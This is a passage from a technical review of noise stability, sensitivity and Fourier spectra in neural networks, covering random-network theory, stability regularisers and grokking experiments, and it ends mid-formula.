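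These counts do not translate directly into Fourier weights. For example, an AND interaction between four words has an effect only if all four are present, but two thirds of its variance lies at degrees 1 and 2 of the Fourier expansion and only one fifteenth at degree 4. The theory behind these studies also does not establish that high orders are negligible. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* lists their being negligible as one of the conditions under which sparse interactions emerge.

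Boix-Adsera and Tessler (2026) provide the most direct evidence in *Model Hypnosis*, where they computed complete spectra. Each prompt listed ten animals and ended with the question of whether the model preferred the number 5 or 7. Each position in the list had two possible animals, which makes 2^10 = 1,024 prompts. They ran all of them, recorded the log-odds of the two answers, and calculated every Fourier coefficient exactly. They repeated this for 16 random choices of animals and reported shares of the variance, which exclude the mean.

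For Qwen2.5-7B, degree 1 accounted for 87.3% of the variance, degrees 1 and 2 together for 96.8%, and degrees 7 to 10 for about 0.04%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the first two degrees accounted for 95.2%. In both models the share fell steadily as the degree rose, and it did so for lists of 12 and 14 animals too. Most of the variance was also at degree 1 when the choice was between two wordings of each of ten sentences.

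Qwen's spectrum is known, so we can check the two bounds against it. The true share of weight at degree 7 and above is about 0.0004. Average sensitivity would give a bound of about 0.17, and noise stability at ρ = 0.9 would give about 0.22. Both are more than 400 times too high. Average sensitivity gives the tighter bound because there is almost no weight above the cutoff. The advantage that Haris and colleagues found for noise stability requires a longer tail than Qwen's. But ten animals in a fixed sentence are a much narrower test than 256 free tokens, so Qwen's spectrum does not rule out a long tail in RoBERTa.

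Degree 1 is not always so dominant. Boix-Adsera and Tessler also fitted additive formulas, in which each position contributes separately, to 16 models in 12 settings. The settings had up to 20 positions, with several options for each position. The median R² on new prompts was about 0.75, but values ranged from roughly 0.3 to 0.99.

Boix-Adsera and Tessler's results also suggest that a model's output can be low-degree and still depend on many inputs. For each position, they compared its contributions in the two prompts that pushed the answer furthest in opposite directions. From these differences they calculated an effective number of positions, which is 1 if a single position produces the whole effect and equals the total number of positions if all contribute equally. It was 9.3 out of 10 for a list of animals given to Qwen2.5-32B, and 17.6 out of 20 for a story with reworded sentences given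 to Gemma-2-9B. An exception was a block of technical settings given to Qwen3-14B, where one field dominated and the effective number was 4.0 out of 12.

These figures show that a language model's output can be close to a sum of separate contributions and still depend on nearly every part of the input that varies. Influence may be less widely spread in ordinary text, because the positions in these lists and stories were deliberately similar and the rest of the prompt was fixed.

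## How noise stability changes from layer to layer, 2016 to 2026

The spectra researchers have measured in language models describe whole networks. Explaining them would require knowing how each layer changes the agreement between an input and its noisy copy. Exact answers exist mainly for very wide networks with random weights. Researchers derived the main formulas in 2016 for a different purpose, to explain how depth lets networks compute complicated functions.

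### Two inputs in a random network

In *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016) tracked pairs of inputs through fully connected networks. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant called a bias, and applies an activation function φ, such as ReLU or tanh (a smooth S-shaped curve between -1 and 1). The weights are Gaussian with variance σ_w²/N, where N is the number of units in the previous layer, and the biases are Gaussian with variance σ_b².

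In a very wide network, the sums that a unit computes for two inputs behave like a pair of Gaussian variables. Their variance q typically settles within about four layers at a value that satisfies

q = σ_w² · E[φ(√q · z)²] + σ_b²

where z is a standard Gaussian. Their correlation c takes about 20 layers to settle. Each layer replaces c with

C(c) = (σ_w² · E[φ(√q · z₁) φ(√q · z₂)] + σ_b²) / q

where z₁ and z₂ are standard Gaussians with correlation c. The function C is the correlation map.

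The expectation in this formula is the Gaussian noise stability of the activation function at ρ = c. The map is therefore Σ_k w_k · c^k, where w_k is the share of weight at degree k and the biases add to w₀. If the inputs have many independent coordinates, applying the map L times to ρ gives the expected noise stability of an L-layer network's output, as a share of the output's mean square.

Identical inputs stay identical, so C(1) = 1. The slope of the map at that point, χ = Σ_k k · w_k, is the average degree, weighted by w_k. If χ is below 1, the network is in the ordered phase, where any two inputs become more alike with each layer. If χ is above 1, it is in the chaotic phase, where nearby inputs move apart until their correlation reaches a fixed value below 1.

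When the map is applied repeatedly, its slopes at 1 multiply, so L layers have slope χ^L. The slope of noise stability at ρ = 1 is the counterpart of average sensitivity, so average sensitivity grows or shrinks exponentially with depth. With χ = 1.2, 20 layers multiply it by 38, and with χ = 0.8 they reduce it to about 1%. For tanh without biases, χ is above 1 whenever σ_w is above 1, because tanh is an odd function and has no weight at degree 0. Large biases add weight at degree 0 and can bring the network into the ordered phase.

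Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Information Propagation*, connected the phases to training. In the ordered phase, the distance of c from 1 is eventually multiplied by χ at each layer, so it falls like e^(-L/ξ), where the depth scale ξ is -1/ln χ. ξ is about 9.5 layers at χ = 0.9 and about 100 at χ = 0.99, and it becomes infinite at χ = 1. They trained networks of many depths on images of handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, and training succeeded only when the depth was not much larger than ξ. This result concerns whether a network can fit its data, not whether it generalises.

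### Two recurrences for ReLU

Haris and colleagues give the noise stability of a single ReLU unit. For standard Gaussians X and Y with correlation ρ,

E[ReLU(X) ReLU(Y)] = (1/2π) · (√(1-ρ²) + ρ(π - arccos ρ))

At ρ = 0 this is 1/(2π), or about 0.16, which is the square of the unit's average output. At ρ = 1 it is ½, the unit's mean square.

Haris and colleagues follow stability through many layers by using each layer's stability as the next layer's ρ. They replace the one-layer formula with its linear approximation, 1/(2π) + ρ/4, and obtain a limit of 2/(3π), or about 0.212. The full formula has a limit of about 0.217. They use the term "weak dampening" because stability falls but not to zero.

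The correlation map instead divides by the mean square at every layer:

C(c) = (1/π) · (√(1-c²) + c(π - arccos c))

Starting from c = 0, it gives 0.32, 0.49, 0.60 and so on, with a limit of 1.

The recurrences disagree because the undivided product is not a correlation. Two identical inputs have correlation 1 at every layer, but the undivided recurrence gives 0.50, 0.30 and 0.24 for them and then approaches 0.217. The undivided product in an ordinary ReLU network does not approach 0.217 either. With weights of variance 1/N and no biases, each layer halves the mean square, so the product tends to zero while the correlation tends to 1. With weights of variance 2/N, a common choice for ReLU, the mean square stays constant and the product approaches it. Haris and colleagues report that the stability of a simulated deep network also levels off above zero, but both recurrences predict this, so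 the result does not favor either one.

The limit of 0.217 does describe a network with dropout, which switches off random units. Suppose the weights have variance 1/N and each layer switches off a random half of its units, chosen separately for each of the two inputs, and doubles the outputs of the rest. The formulas of Schoenholz and colleagues then give exactly the undivided recurrence. Each layer adds new random noise, so even two identical inputs produce different layer outputs.

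A deep ReLU network maps even unrelated inputs to similar outputs, so its output is almost constant. A correlation near 1 therefore does not mean that the network preserves the differences between inputs. To measure the stability of what still varies, the last column of the table subtracts the constant part, as with the language models. It shows (a - b)/(1 - b), where a is the correlation for inputs that started at 0.9 and b is the correlation for unrelated inputs.

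| ReLU layers | Undivided recurrence from 0 | Correlation map from 0 | Correlation map from 0.9 | Stability after subtracting the constant part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.159 | 0.32 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 0.201 | 0.49 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.213 | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 0.217 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.66 |
| 100 | 0.217 | 0.996 | 0.997 | 0.19 |

With depth, the output as a whole becomes more stable, but its varying part becomes less stable. The average degree explains both changes. For ReLU, χ is exactly 1 because the 32% of its weight at degree 0 offsets the weight at degree 2 and above, so the average degree stays at 1 at every depth. After ten layers, 87% of the weight is constant, so the other 13% must have an average degree of about 8. After 100 layers, the 0.4% that still varies has an average degree of about 280.

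Di Lillo, Marinucci and colleagues (2024), in *Spectral Complexity of Deep Neural Networks*, proved a similar result for inputs on a sphere, where spherical harmonics replace the Hermite polynomials. As a random ReLU network gets deeper, the average degree of its spectrum tends to 0, but the average squared degree never falls below 1. They interpret this to mean that the function is nearly flat apart from isolated spikes. In their simulations, only a few degrees held at least 99% of the weight, however deep the network was. For tanh, the moments of the degree grow exponentially with depth. *Phase Transitions in the Fluctuations of Functionals of Random Neural Networks* (2026) describes the same division by slope, in which the weight moves to ever higher frequencies when χ is above 1.

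### Attention layers

Haris and colleagues also analyzed a single attention layer whose input is n tokens, each a vector of d independent standard Gaussians. The score between tokens xᵢ and xⱼ is xᵢWxⱼ, where W is the product of the layer's query and key matrices. The layer averages the tokens, weighted according to these scores, and multiplies the result by a value matrix. The theorems apply when n is fixed and d goes to infinity.

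If W is the identity matrix, a token's score with itself is about d, while its scores with other tokens are only of order √d. For large d, each token therefore puts nearly all its weight on itself, and the layer does little more than multiply each token by the value matrix. Such a layer is linear, so the stability of each output coordinate is

ρ · γ²

where γ is the length of the corresponding column of the value matrix. Haris and colleagues argue that the same holds when W = UUᵀ for a random matrix U with far fewer columns than rows, because multiplying by U roughly preserves the inner products between tokens.

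If the entries of W are independent standard Gaussians, each token puts nearly all its weight on whichever token happens to have the highest score. Noise can change which one that is. If the choice stays the same, the output has stability ρ · γ² as before. If it changes, the two outputs come from independent tokens and their product averages zero. The stability is therefore

ρ · s(ρ) · γ²

where s(ρ) is the probability that the token still attends to the same token after noise. Each score depends on two token vectors, so the scores before and after noise have correlation ρ².

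With two tokens, s(ρ) is 1 - arccos(ρ²)/π by the angle argument for majority. This is 0.94 at ρ = 0.99 and 0.80 at ρ = 0.9, where the stability falls to 0.72 · γ². With more tokens, the choice is more likely to change. Near ρ = 1 the loss of stability is proportional to √(1-ρ), as it is for the sign function, because choosing the highest score also makes the output jump.

Haris and colleagues' simulations of single layers agree with these formulas, but the random case is a poor model of a transformer at the start of training. Its attention scores have a standard deviation of about d. Transformers normally divide the scores by √d, a step Haris and colleagues leave out, and start with much smaller query and key weights. Their scores therefore have a standard deviation of about 1, so each token spreads its attention over many others.

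The theory also omits residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, and layer normalisation. Both would matter over many layers. Residual connections slow the change in correlation. For example, if a random layer's output is the same size as its input, the new correlation is the average of c and C(c). Layer normalisation resets the size of each vector, so the divided recurrence is more relevant.

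For a stack of attention and ReLU layers with W equal to the identity, Haris and colleagues combined the two formulas and predicted that stability would approach 2/(π(4-γ²)), which is 0.21 at γ = 1 and 0.17 at γ = 0.5. In simulations, stability stayed above zero at γ = 1 but fell to zero for γ below 1. They attribute the failed prediction to the output shrinking exponentially. The recurrence accounts for only part of this shrinkage because it multiplies ρ by γ² but leaves the term 1/(2π) unchanged. That term is the square of ReLU's average output, which also shrinks by a factor of γ² when the inputs shrink by a factor of γ.

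As a more rigorous alternative, Haris and colleagues derived upper and lower bounds on stability that carry over from one layer to the next. For attention, they assume that every entry of one input is positively correlated with every entry of the other. Independent Gaussian coordinates do not satisfy this, because different coordinates have correlation zero. The bounds also contain a factor

E = exp(4d²B² · ‖W_K‖ · ‖W_Q‖)

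where B limits the size of the input entries, and ‖W_K‖ and ‖W_Q‖ are the norms of the key and query matrices. The upper bound is at least E² times the lower one. With d = 64, B = 1 and both norms equal to 0.1, E² is about 10^142. Haris and colleagues leave the tightness of the bounds to further experiments, but a gap of this size makes them useless for networks of ordinary width.

### Random networks of sign units

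Jonasson, Steif and Zetterqvist (2023), in *Noise Sensitivity and Stability of Deep Neural Networks for Binary Classification*, studied networks in which every unit outputs the sign of its weighted sum. The input has n bits, each layer has n units, the weights are standard Gaussians, and there are no biases. If two inputs to a layer differ in a fraction v of their bits, the angle argument shows that each unit in the layer gives different outputs with probability

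g(v) = (2/π) · arcsin √v

This is the correlation map for sign units, written in terms of disagreement. Its slope at v = 0 is infinite, so small differences grow very fast. Flipping one of 1,000 input bits changes about 2% of the units in the first layer, 9% in the second, 19% in the third, 29% in the fourth and 41% in the sixth. The share approaches one half, where the two signals are unrelated.

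Jonasson and colleagues use definitions of noise sensitivity and noise stability for a sequence of functions as n grows. A sequence is noise sensitive if, for every fixed noise rate, the covariance between the outputs before and after noise tends to zero. It is noise stable if the probability of a changed output tends to zero with the noise rate, uniformly in n. For example, parities are noise sensitive and majorities are noise stable. Constant functions meet both definitions because their covariance is zero and their output never changes.

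A random network requires a further choice. The quenched version of each definition draws the weights first, then asks whether the resulting network has the property with high probability. The annealed version averages over the weights, the input and the noise together. The two are equivalent for noise stability but not for noise sensitivity, because

annealed covariance = average quenched covariance + variance of the mean output across networks

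For example, suppose half of all networks always return +1 and the other half always return -1. The quenched covariance is 0, but the annealed covariance is 1, because the output on one input reveals which half the network belongs to.

The main theorem of Jonasson and colleagues shows that a network is noise stable if its number of layers stays bounded and the function that turns the last layer into an answer is noise stable. If the number of layers grows with n, however slowly, the network is noise sensitive in the quenched sense. It is also noise sensitive in the annealed sense unless the depth becomes exponential in n. At such extreme depths, chance eventually makes the signals from the original and noisy inputs either identical or exact opposites, so a final function that treats opposite signals alike gives the same answer for both.

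Deep networks are instead noise stable if the correlation between the weights of different units in a layer approaches 1 fast enough as n grows. Jonasson and colleagues also studied a simple convolutional network in which each unit takes the majority of an odd number of neighbouring units. It is noise stable if the groups for neighbouring units are shifted by one position, but noise sensitive if they are shifted by two or more.

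Jonasson (2026), in *Annealed correlation and quenched noise sensitivity in biased deep neural networks*, added a random bias to every unit, with variance c times that of the weighted sum. The disagreement map becomes

g_c(v) = (2/π) · arcsin √(v/(1+c))

A unit's bias is the same for both inputs, so it makes the two outputs more likely to agree, and disagreement now settles at a value v_c below one half. For c = 1, v_c is about 0.21, so two unrelated inputs receive different answers only about 21% of the time.

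The annealed covariance tends to 1 - 2v_c, which is about 0.58 for c = 1, but the quenched covariance tends to zero. All of the 0.58 comes from differences between networks, since each network gives one of the two answers more often than the other. Beyond this imbalance, a network's answer on one input is almost no help in predicting its answer on the noisy copy. The result holds for depths that grow faster than log log n, up to an exponential in √n. It also holds when the noise flips a single bit, provided that the noise cannot produce a negative covariance for any Boolean function.

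### Why random networks can be both simple and noise sensitive

Depth and activation function largely determine which description fits. The simple random networks of De Palma and colleagues are very wide, with ReLU units and a fixed number of layers. Since χ = 1 for ReLU, their layers do not move nearby inputs further apart. The only jump occurs when the network converts its final score into a label.

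A network of sign units has such a jump in every layer. For small v, g(v) is about (2/π)√v, so k layers turn a disagreement of 1/n into one of order n^(-1/2^k), and average sensitivity is of order n^(1-1/2^k). For 1,000 input bits and three layers, counting the output layer, average sensitivity is about 195, compared with at most about 20 for the ReLU networks. For any fixed k, the sign network is still noise stable in the sense of Jonasson and colleagues, as the majority function is.

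In *Space of Functions Computed by Deep-Layered Machines*, Mozeika, Li and Saad (2020) took the width of random networks to infinity first and then the depth. In this limit, ReLU networks compute only constant functions. Networks of sign units compute all odd functions with equal probability, or all Boolean functions if the input includes an extra bit that is always 1. Constant functions count as noise sensitive when the definition uses quenched covariance, so under that definition a network can be both extremely simple and noise sensitive.

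The units of a spiking network add up inputs over several time steps, send a spike when the total crosses a threshold, and then lower the total. Araya and colleagues proved that flipping up to about √n of the n input bits is unlikely to change the output of a wide random spiking network, provided its depth is fixed and n is large enough. Up to constants and logarithms, the probability of a change is at most ν^(1/2^(2L+1)), where ν is the share of flipped bits and L is the number of layers.

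This bound is of little use for networks of practical size. If we ignore constants and logarithms, the bound for one layer and √n flips falls below 10% only when n exceeds 10^16. With three layers, n would have to exceed 10^256. Araya and colleagues also define "spectral simplicity" loosely, allowing weight at degrees up to about √(n log n), or about 72 for a 784-pixel image. They acknowledge that this is a weaker notion of simplicity than the one De Palma and colleagues use.

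| Random network | Depth | Typical function of n bits |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, very wide | Fixed | Average sensitivity at most of order √n |
| ReLU, very wide | Growing | Almost constant, with a small, unstable remainder |
| Sign, no biases | Fixed at k layers | Noise stable, with average sensitivity of order n^(1-1/2^k) |
| Sign, no biases | Growing | Noise sensitive, with average sensitivity near n/2 |
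| Sign, with biases | Growing | Leans towards one answer but is otherwise noise sensitive |
| Spiking, wide | Fixed | Stable under about √n flips if n is extremely large |

Training can move a network away from all of these limits. Araya and colleagues trained three-layer spiking networks on handwritten digits to 98% training accuracy. When they flipped each input component with a probability between 1/n and 1/√n, the trained networks changed their answers much less often than random ones. The reduction was smaller on CIFAR-10, where training accuracy reached only 84%. Bhattamishra and colleagues found that training had the opposite effect on transformers and LSTMs, but those networks had to fit random labels.

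## Training networks to be more stable, 2023 to 2026

Comparing trained networks can show that stable ones tend to generalise better, but not that stability is the cause. A more direct test is to keep the architecture and data fixed and add a term to the loss that discourages instability. Researchers have built such terms from both average sensitivity and noise stability. The terms made image classifiers more robust to corrupted images. The evidence that they also speed up learning is weaker.

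### Penalising changes in the output

Gradient descent cannot reduce average sensitivity directly. Sensitivity is a count of changed labels, and a tiny change to the weights usually changes no labels, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Training usually penalizes the squared change in the network's continuous scores instead. For a function f of n bits, flipping one randomly chosen bit produces an average squared change of 4 · I[f]/n, where I[f] is the average sensitivity, so penalizing this change also penalizes average sensitivity.

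Vasudeva and colleagues adapted this idea to images. They trained ViT-small, a vision transformer, on CIFAR-10 in two modified ways:

- **Regularisation:** They added Gaussian noise of variance 1 to one random patch of each image and penalised the squared difference between the outputs for the original and noisy images.
- **Augmentation:** They added noisy copies of the training images, with noise of variance 0.1 and the original labels.

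Both methods lowered the network's sensitivity. Vasudeva and colleagues then tested the networks on CIFAR-10-C, a set of CIFAR-10 test images with 14 types of corruption, such as blur, noise, fog and compression. Both methods improved accuracy on these images, most clearly for noise and blur.

This is better evidence than the same paper's comparison between architectures, because here only the training changed. In that comparison, transformers were both less sensitive and more robust than convolutional networks, but the networks also differed in many other ways. Part of the gain from training is unsurprising, since a network trained on Gaussian noise should cope better with noisy test images. Gains on weather effects would be stronger evidence of general robustness, but they were smaller.

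Vasudeva and colleagues also measured how sharp the minima were by adding Gaussian noise to the trained weights. With regularisation, the average change in the output fell from 39.2 to 9.0, and the share of changed predictions fell from 53% to 40%. The fall in the average change probably exaggerates the effect, because a penalty on squared differences encourages smaller scores. Dividing all of a network's scores by four would also divide the change in output by four, without altering any prediction. Such scaling doesn't affect the share of changed predictions, which fell by only about a quarter.

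A linear model shows why the two kinds of noise are related. If the output is the inner product of the weights θ and the input x, then moving the input by Δx changes the output by θ·Δx, and so does moving the weights by (θ·Δx)x/‖x‖². Hahn and Rofin's theorem connects sensitivity with sharpness for transformers on long inputs, and this experiment suggests a similar connection for images.

### Noise inside a language model

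In *Improving Pre-trained Language Model Fine-tuning with Noise Stability Regularization* (2022, published in a journal in 2023), Hua, Li and colleagues applied a squared-difference penalty to hidden layers during fine-tuning. Fine-tuning continues training an existing language model on a smaller dataset for a particular task, and the results can vary widely with the random seed.

Hua and colleagues use "noise stability" roughly as Arora and colleagues do, to mean how well a network damps noise injected at one of its layers. In RoBERTa-large, they found that noise faded in the lower layers but fluctuated in the higher ones. Fine-tuned models that damped the noise better tended to be more accurate.

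Their method runs each example through the network twice, once with noise added to the input of a chosen layer b. The penalty is

Σ_r λ_r · ‖f_r(x) - f_r(x + noise)‖²

where f_r is the output of layer r, the sum runs over layer b and all later layers, and λ_r sets the weight of each layer. The noise is either Gaussian or a random combination of the directions from x to its nearest neighbours in the data. The second version keeps the noisy points closer to realistic inputs.

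Simply training on noisy inputs has a similar effect to penalising the squared gradient, but it also adds a second-derivative term that can be negative. A squared difference is never negative, so penalising it avoids this problem. Hua and colleagues report better results than several rival fine-tuning methods on text classification and question answering. An earlier version, *Noise Stability Regularization for Improving BERT Fine-tuning* (2021), reports a higher average score and less variation between runs.

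### Rewarding agreement under noise

Haris and colleagues use a product of outputs instead of a squared difference. Let M(X)_i be the probability that the network assigns to class i on input X, and let Y be a noisy copy of X. The loss is

ordinary loss - γ · Σ_i M(X)_i · M(Y)_i

where γ sets the strength of the new term. The sum is the probability that two labels would match if we drew one from M(X) and the other from M(Y). One training iteration works as follows:

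1. Run the network on a batch of training examples and compute the ordinary loss.
2. Make a noisy copy of each input by keeping each token with probability (1+ρ)/2 and otherwise replacing it with a uniformly random token.
3. Run the network on the noisy copies, multiply the two probabilities for each class and add up the products.
4. Subtract γ times the batch average of this sum from the loss, and update the weights.

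This noise redraws tokens instead of flipping bits, so the correlation is c = (1+ρ)/2, not ρ. The sparse parity runs used ρ = 0.05, which gives a correlation of about 0.53. The modular addition runs used ρ = 0.25, which gives about 0.63.

With two classes, we can write the probabilities as (1+f)/2 and (1-f)/2, where f lies between -1 and 1. The sum of products is then ½ + ½f(X)f(Y), and its average over uniformly random bits is

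½ + ½ · Stab_c[f]

So the term does reward noise stability, but at correlation c instead of ρ.

It also rewards confidence. A network that always gives both classes probability ½ never changes its output under noise, yet its score is only ½. A network that always gives the same class probability 1 scores 1. A squared-difference penalty is zero for both networks. For the same noise on random bits, its average is

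E[(f(X) - f(Y))²] = 2 · Σ_k (1 - c^k) · W^k[f]

This penalty discourages weight at every degree above zero, most strongly at high degrees, while the product term rewards weight at every degree, most strongly at low degrees. The two are equivalent only if the mean square of f is fixed, as it is when the outputs are exactly ±1.

### Faster learning in three tasks

Haris and colleagues tested their term on two tasks associated with grokking, a sudden rise in test accuracy long after a network has fitted its training data. The first was addition modulo 113, where the network takes two numbers and outputs the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. The network had two layers and was trained on 2,000 of the 12,769 possible pairs. The second was computing the parity of 2 or 3 unknown bits among 10 to 100, with some training labels flipped at random.

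They also trained a small language model to predict the next token, using 1,000 sequences of 20 tokens each from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text. The model had four layers of width 30 and a vocabulary of 500 tokens.

| Task | Iterations without the term | Iterations with the term | Reduction in iterations | Speed-up factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 113 | about 4,500 | about 3,300 | 27% | 1.4 |
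| WikiText-2, to 70% accuracy | 4,000 | 1,000 | 75% | 4 |

The paper reports a 36% acceleration for modular addition and a 75% speed-up for WikiText-2, but the two figures measure different things. The 36% comes from dividing 4,500 by 3,300, while the 75% is the share of iterations saved. By that second measure, the figure for modular addition is 27%. For sparse parity, Haris and colleagues report a speed-up of about 35%. If they calculated it as they did for modular addition, the saving is about 26%.

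Fewer iterations do not necessarily mean less computation. Haris and colleagues note that the term needs one additional forward pass per iteration. A backward pass usually takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, so the extra forward pass alone adds about a third to each iteration. The 3,300 iterations for modular addition would then take as much computation as 4,400 ordinary ones, which saves almost nothing. If the gradient also passes through the noisy copy, as the formula implies, each iteration takes about twice as much computation, and modular addition takes more in total than it would without the term. The WikiText-2 run would still save about half.

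The experiments also show little about how much the results depend on chance. Haris and colleagues used the same random seed in every run, so both networks started with the same weights, but training times can vary widely between seeds. In *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay* (2026), one method for speeding up grokking stalled 6 of 20 runs, but none of 40 runs stalled after changes that limited a side effect of the method.

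The learning rate is another possible cause. Haris and colleagues reduced it whenever the validation loss stopped improving, and for modular addition they multiplied it by 0.8 after waiting 10 epochs (passes through the training data). Roughly 110 epochs without improvement would reduce the learning rate to about a tenth of its earlier value. Grokking involves long periods without improvement, so a term that causes even small early improvements in validation loss could speed up training by keeping the learning rate high.

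Haris and colleagues found their best WikiText-2 result by searching over many combinations of ρ and γ. Several combinations helped, but the best of many runs tends to beat a single ordinary run even if the term has no effect. The vocabulary of 500 also makes the task much easier than ordinary language modelling, especially if all rarer words share one token.

Haris and colleagues do not compare their term with other ways to speed up grokking. They mention weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights, when describing the WikiText-2 runs, but it is unclear whether they used it in every run or only as a separate comparison.

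There are many other ways to speed up grokking. *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025) lists methods that amplify slowly changing gradients, augment the data or reuse embeddings from smaller networks. *Radial Suppression Accelerates Algorithmic Generalization* (2026) reports speed-ups of up to 6 times from penalising the size of a network's activations. Singh, Misra and Orvieto (2026), in *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias*, found that moving layer normalisation strongly affects how soon grokking occurs. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published an independent replication of the runs by Haris and colleagues.

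### A more thorough test with gradients

Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *GrokAlign*, penalised the size of the input-output Jacobian, which Novak and colleagues had compared across networks. The penalty discourages the output from changing when very small noise is added to the input. Walker and colleagues trained fully connected networks on images of handwritten digits from ten random starts, and compared how many steps and how much time they took to reach 85% test accuracy.

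With the cross-entropy loss, the usual loss for classification, the penalty cut the number of steps by a factor of 7.6 and the time by a factor of more than 6. With a squared-error loss, the factors were 1.7 and 1.5. In the squared-error runs, training on deliberately perturbed images cut the number of steps by a factor of 1.2 but nearly doubled the time.

Walker and colleagues also did the opposite and kept the Jacobian large. The network then fitted the training data but did not generalise, which is direct evidence that instability can block generalisation, at least in this setting. However, the networks started with unusually large weights, and therefore large Jacobians, to delay generalisation, so a penalty that shrinks the Jacobian is well suited to undoing that delay.

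In a one-layer transformer learning modular addition, the penalty sped up grokking only when Walker and colleagues kept the embeddings fixed during training. They suggest that the transformer normally learns an algorithm that relies on adjusting the embeddings, and that the penalty pushes it towards a different kind of solution.

### Signs of progress before test accuracy rises

Both measures can change while a network's accuracy appears not to improve. Haris and colleagues trained a transformer on sparse parity without their term and tracked its noise stability. Stability began high, then fell towards that of the target function, starting well before the validation loss dropped. They call stability a leading indicator of generalisation.

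Vasudeva and colleagues found the same pattern with average sensitivity. They trained two-layer transformers on the parity of 4 bits out of 40 and divided average sensitivity by the number of bits. In all six configurations, sensitivity rose while accuracy was still near 50%. It settled at 0.1 (4/40) when the network learned the parity.

The high stability at the start of training probably reflects a network whose output hardly depends on its input. Learning any non-constant function then reduces stability. Bhattamishra and colleagues saw sensitivity rise even when transformers fitted random labels, from which a network cannot learn to generalise. A fall in stability therefore shows that the network is learning something, but not necessarily the target function.

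The level at which the measure settles is more informative, but interpreting it requires knowing the target's stability. Haris and colleagues suggest choosing, among models with similar validation loss, the one whose stability is closest to the target's. This is possible for a parity of k bits, whose stability is ρ^k, but rarely for a practical task. The noise must also be the kind the formula assumes. At ρ = ½, the formula gives a parity of two bits a stability of 0.25, but if the noise redraws bits as in the training term, the value is 0.56.

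Sensitivity changed differently on modular addition. Vasudeva and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer and measured how often weak Gaussian noise on the number embeddings changed its answer.

| Epochs | Test accuracy | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 500 | Rises a little | Falls sharply |
| 500 to 3,000 | Low and flat | Rises |
| 3,000 to 9,800 | Low until grokking at the end | Falls steadily |
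| After 9,800 | High | Rises, then falls |

Between epochs 3,000 and 9,800, sensitivity changed while test accuracy and the total size of the weights stayed nearly flat, so sensitivity showed progress that the other two measures did not. But it both rose and fell during training, so a single rise or fall would be hard to interpret without the rest of the curve.

The results for parity and modular addition seem to conflict because the noise affects the correct answer differently in each task. Flipping a relevant bit changes the parity, so a network that has learned parity must be sensitive to those flips. In modular addition, weak noise on an embedding doesn't change the number it represents, so the correct sum stays the same and a perfect network could ignore the noise. If Vasudeva and colleagues had replaced one number with a different one, the correct answer would always have changed, and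 sensitivity should have risen as the network learned the task.

### Why rewarding stability could help with an unstable target

It is less clear why the term used by Haris and colleagues would speed up learning. Sparse parity is less stable than the network is at the start of training, so rewarding stability seems to push the network away from the target.

The term also rewards confidence, which is part of the answer. The table shows the term's score, Σ_i M(X)_i · M(Y)_i, for networks at different stages, using the actual correlations of 0.525 for parity and 0.625 for modular addition. The parity scores assume long inputs, and the modular addition scores assume that the noise affects only the two numbers.

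| Network | Parity of 2 bits | Parity of 3 bits | Addition modulo 113 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives every class the same probability | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Memorises the training data and gives confident, unrelated answers elsewhere | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Computes the target with full confidence | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| Always gives the same answer with full confidence | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A network that starts out unsure therefore raises its score by learning the target, even though the target is unstable. A constant answer would score even higher, but the ordinary loss prevents it because it would fit the training data badly.

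For parity, the term also favours the target over memorisation. A memorising network's outputs on noisy copies are unrelated to its outputs on the originals, while noise often leaves a parity of two or three bits unchanged. In Fourier terms, memorisation needs many high-degree products, and the term lowers the loss least for these. The learned function can therefore be less stable than the network's function at the start of training and still be more stable than other functions that fit the data. This explanation fits the faster learning, but the term seems too weak to account for much of it. With γ = 0.05, moving from a guess to the two-bit parity lowers the loss by only 0.007 through the new term, compared with up to 0.69 through the ordinary loss. The term might still matter on a plateau, where the ordinary gradient is also small.

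For modular addition, this explanation fails because memorisation and the correct algorithm have the same score. Both give their original answer when the noise leaves the two numbers unchanged, which happens about 39% of the time. Otherwise, either network matches its original answer only about once in 113 cases. If the speed-up is real, it must have another cause, such as the path that training takes or the learning-rate schedule.

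The falling sensitivity in the runs by Vasudeva and colleagues does not supply the missing explanation either. They added small noise to the embeddings, and Walker and colleagues penalised a similar kind of sensitivity through the Jacobian. That penalty did not speed up grokking in a transformer with trainable embeddings. The fall in sensitivity may therefore result from learning the algorithm rather than cause it.

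The effect of a penalty also depends on which functions the network would otherwise learn. In *Trapped by simplicity*, for example, transformers learn a wrong function because of their simplicity bias, and adding a loss term based on sensitivity helps them escape it.

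## Cases where either measure misleads about learning, 2026

The function that returns the first bit is a dictator, so it is the simplest balanced function by both measures. Yet a theorem from 2026 implies that a transformer with random weights almost surely fails to compute it once the input is long enough.

### Counting inputs by their sensitivity

The theorem, from *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* by Kövér, Butoi and colleagues, concerns a function's sensitivity profile. A function's sensitivity at an input is the number of pivotal bits there, and its average sensitivity is the mean over all inputs. The profile records how many of the 2^n inputs have each sensitivity from 0 to n.

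| Function of 101 bits | Sensitivity profile | Average sensitivity | Stability at ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First bit | 1 at every input | 1 | 0.90 |
| Majority | 0 at 84% of inputs, 51 at the other 16% | 8.0 | 0.72 |
| Parity | 101 at every input | 101 | almost 0 |

In the theorem, the weights are uniformly random within a bounded region, and the same weights have to work for inputs of every length. The transformer outputs a score, which must be at least ξ for one answer and at most -ξ for the other, where ξ is a fixed margin. Kövér and colleagues prove that with probability 1, for all sufficiently large n, the resulting function has at least

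n^((D-1)/(2L) - 5)

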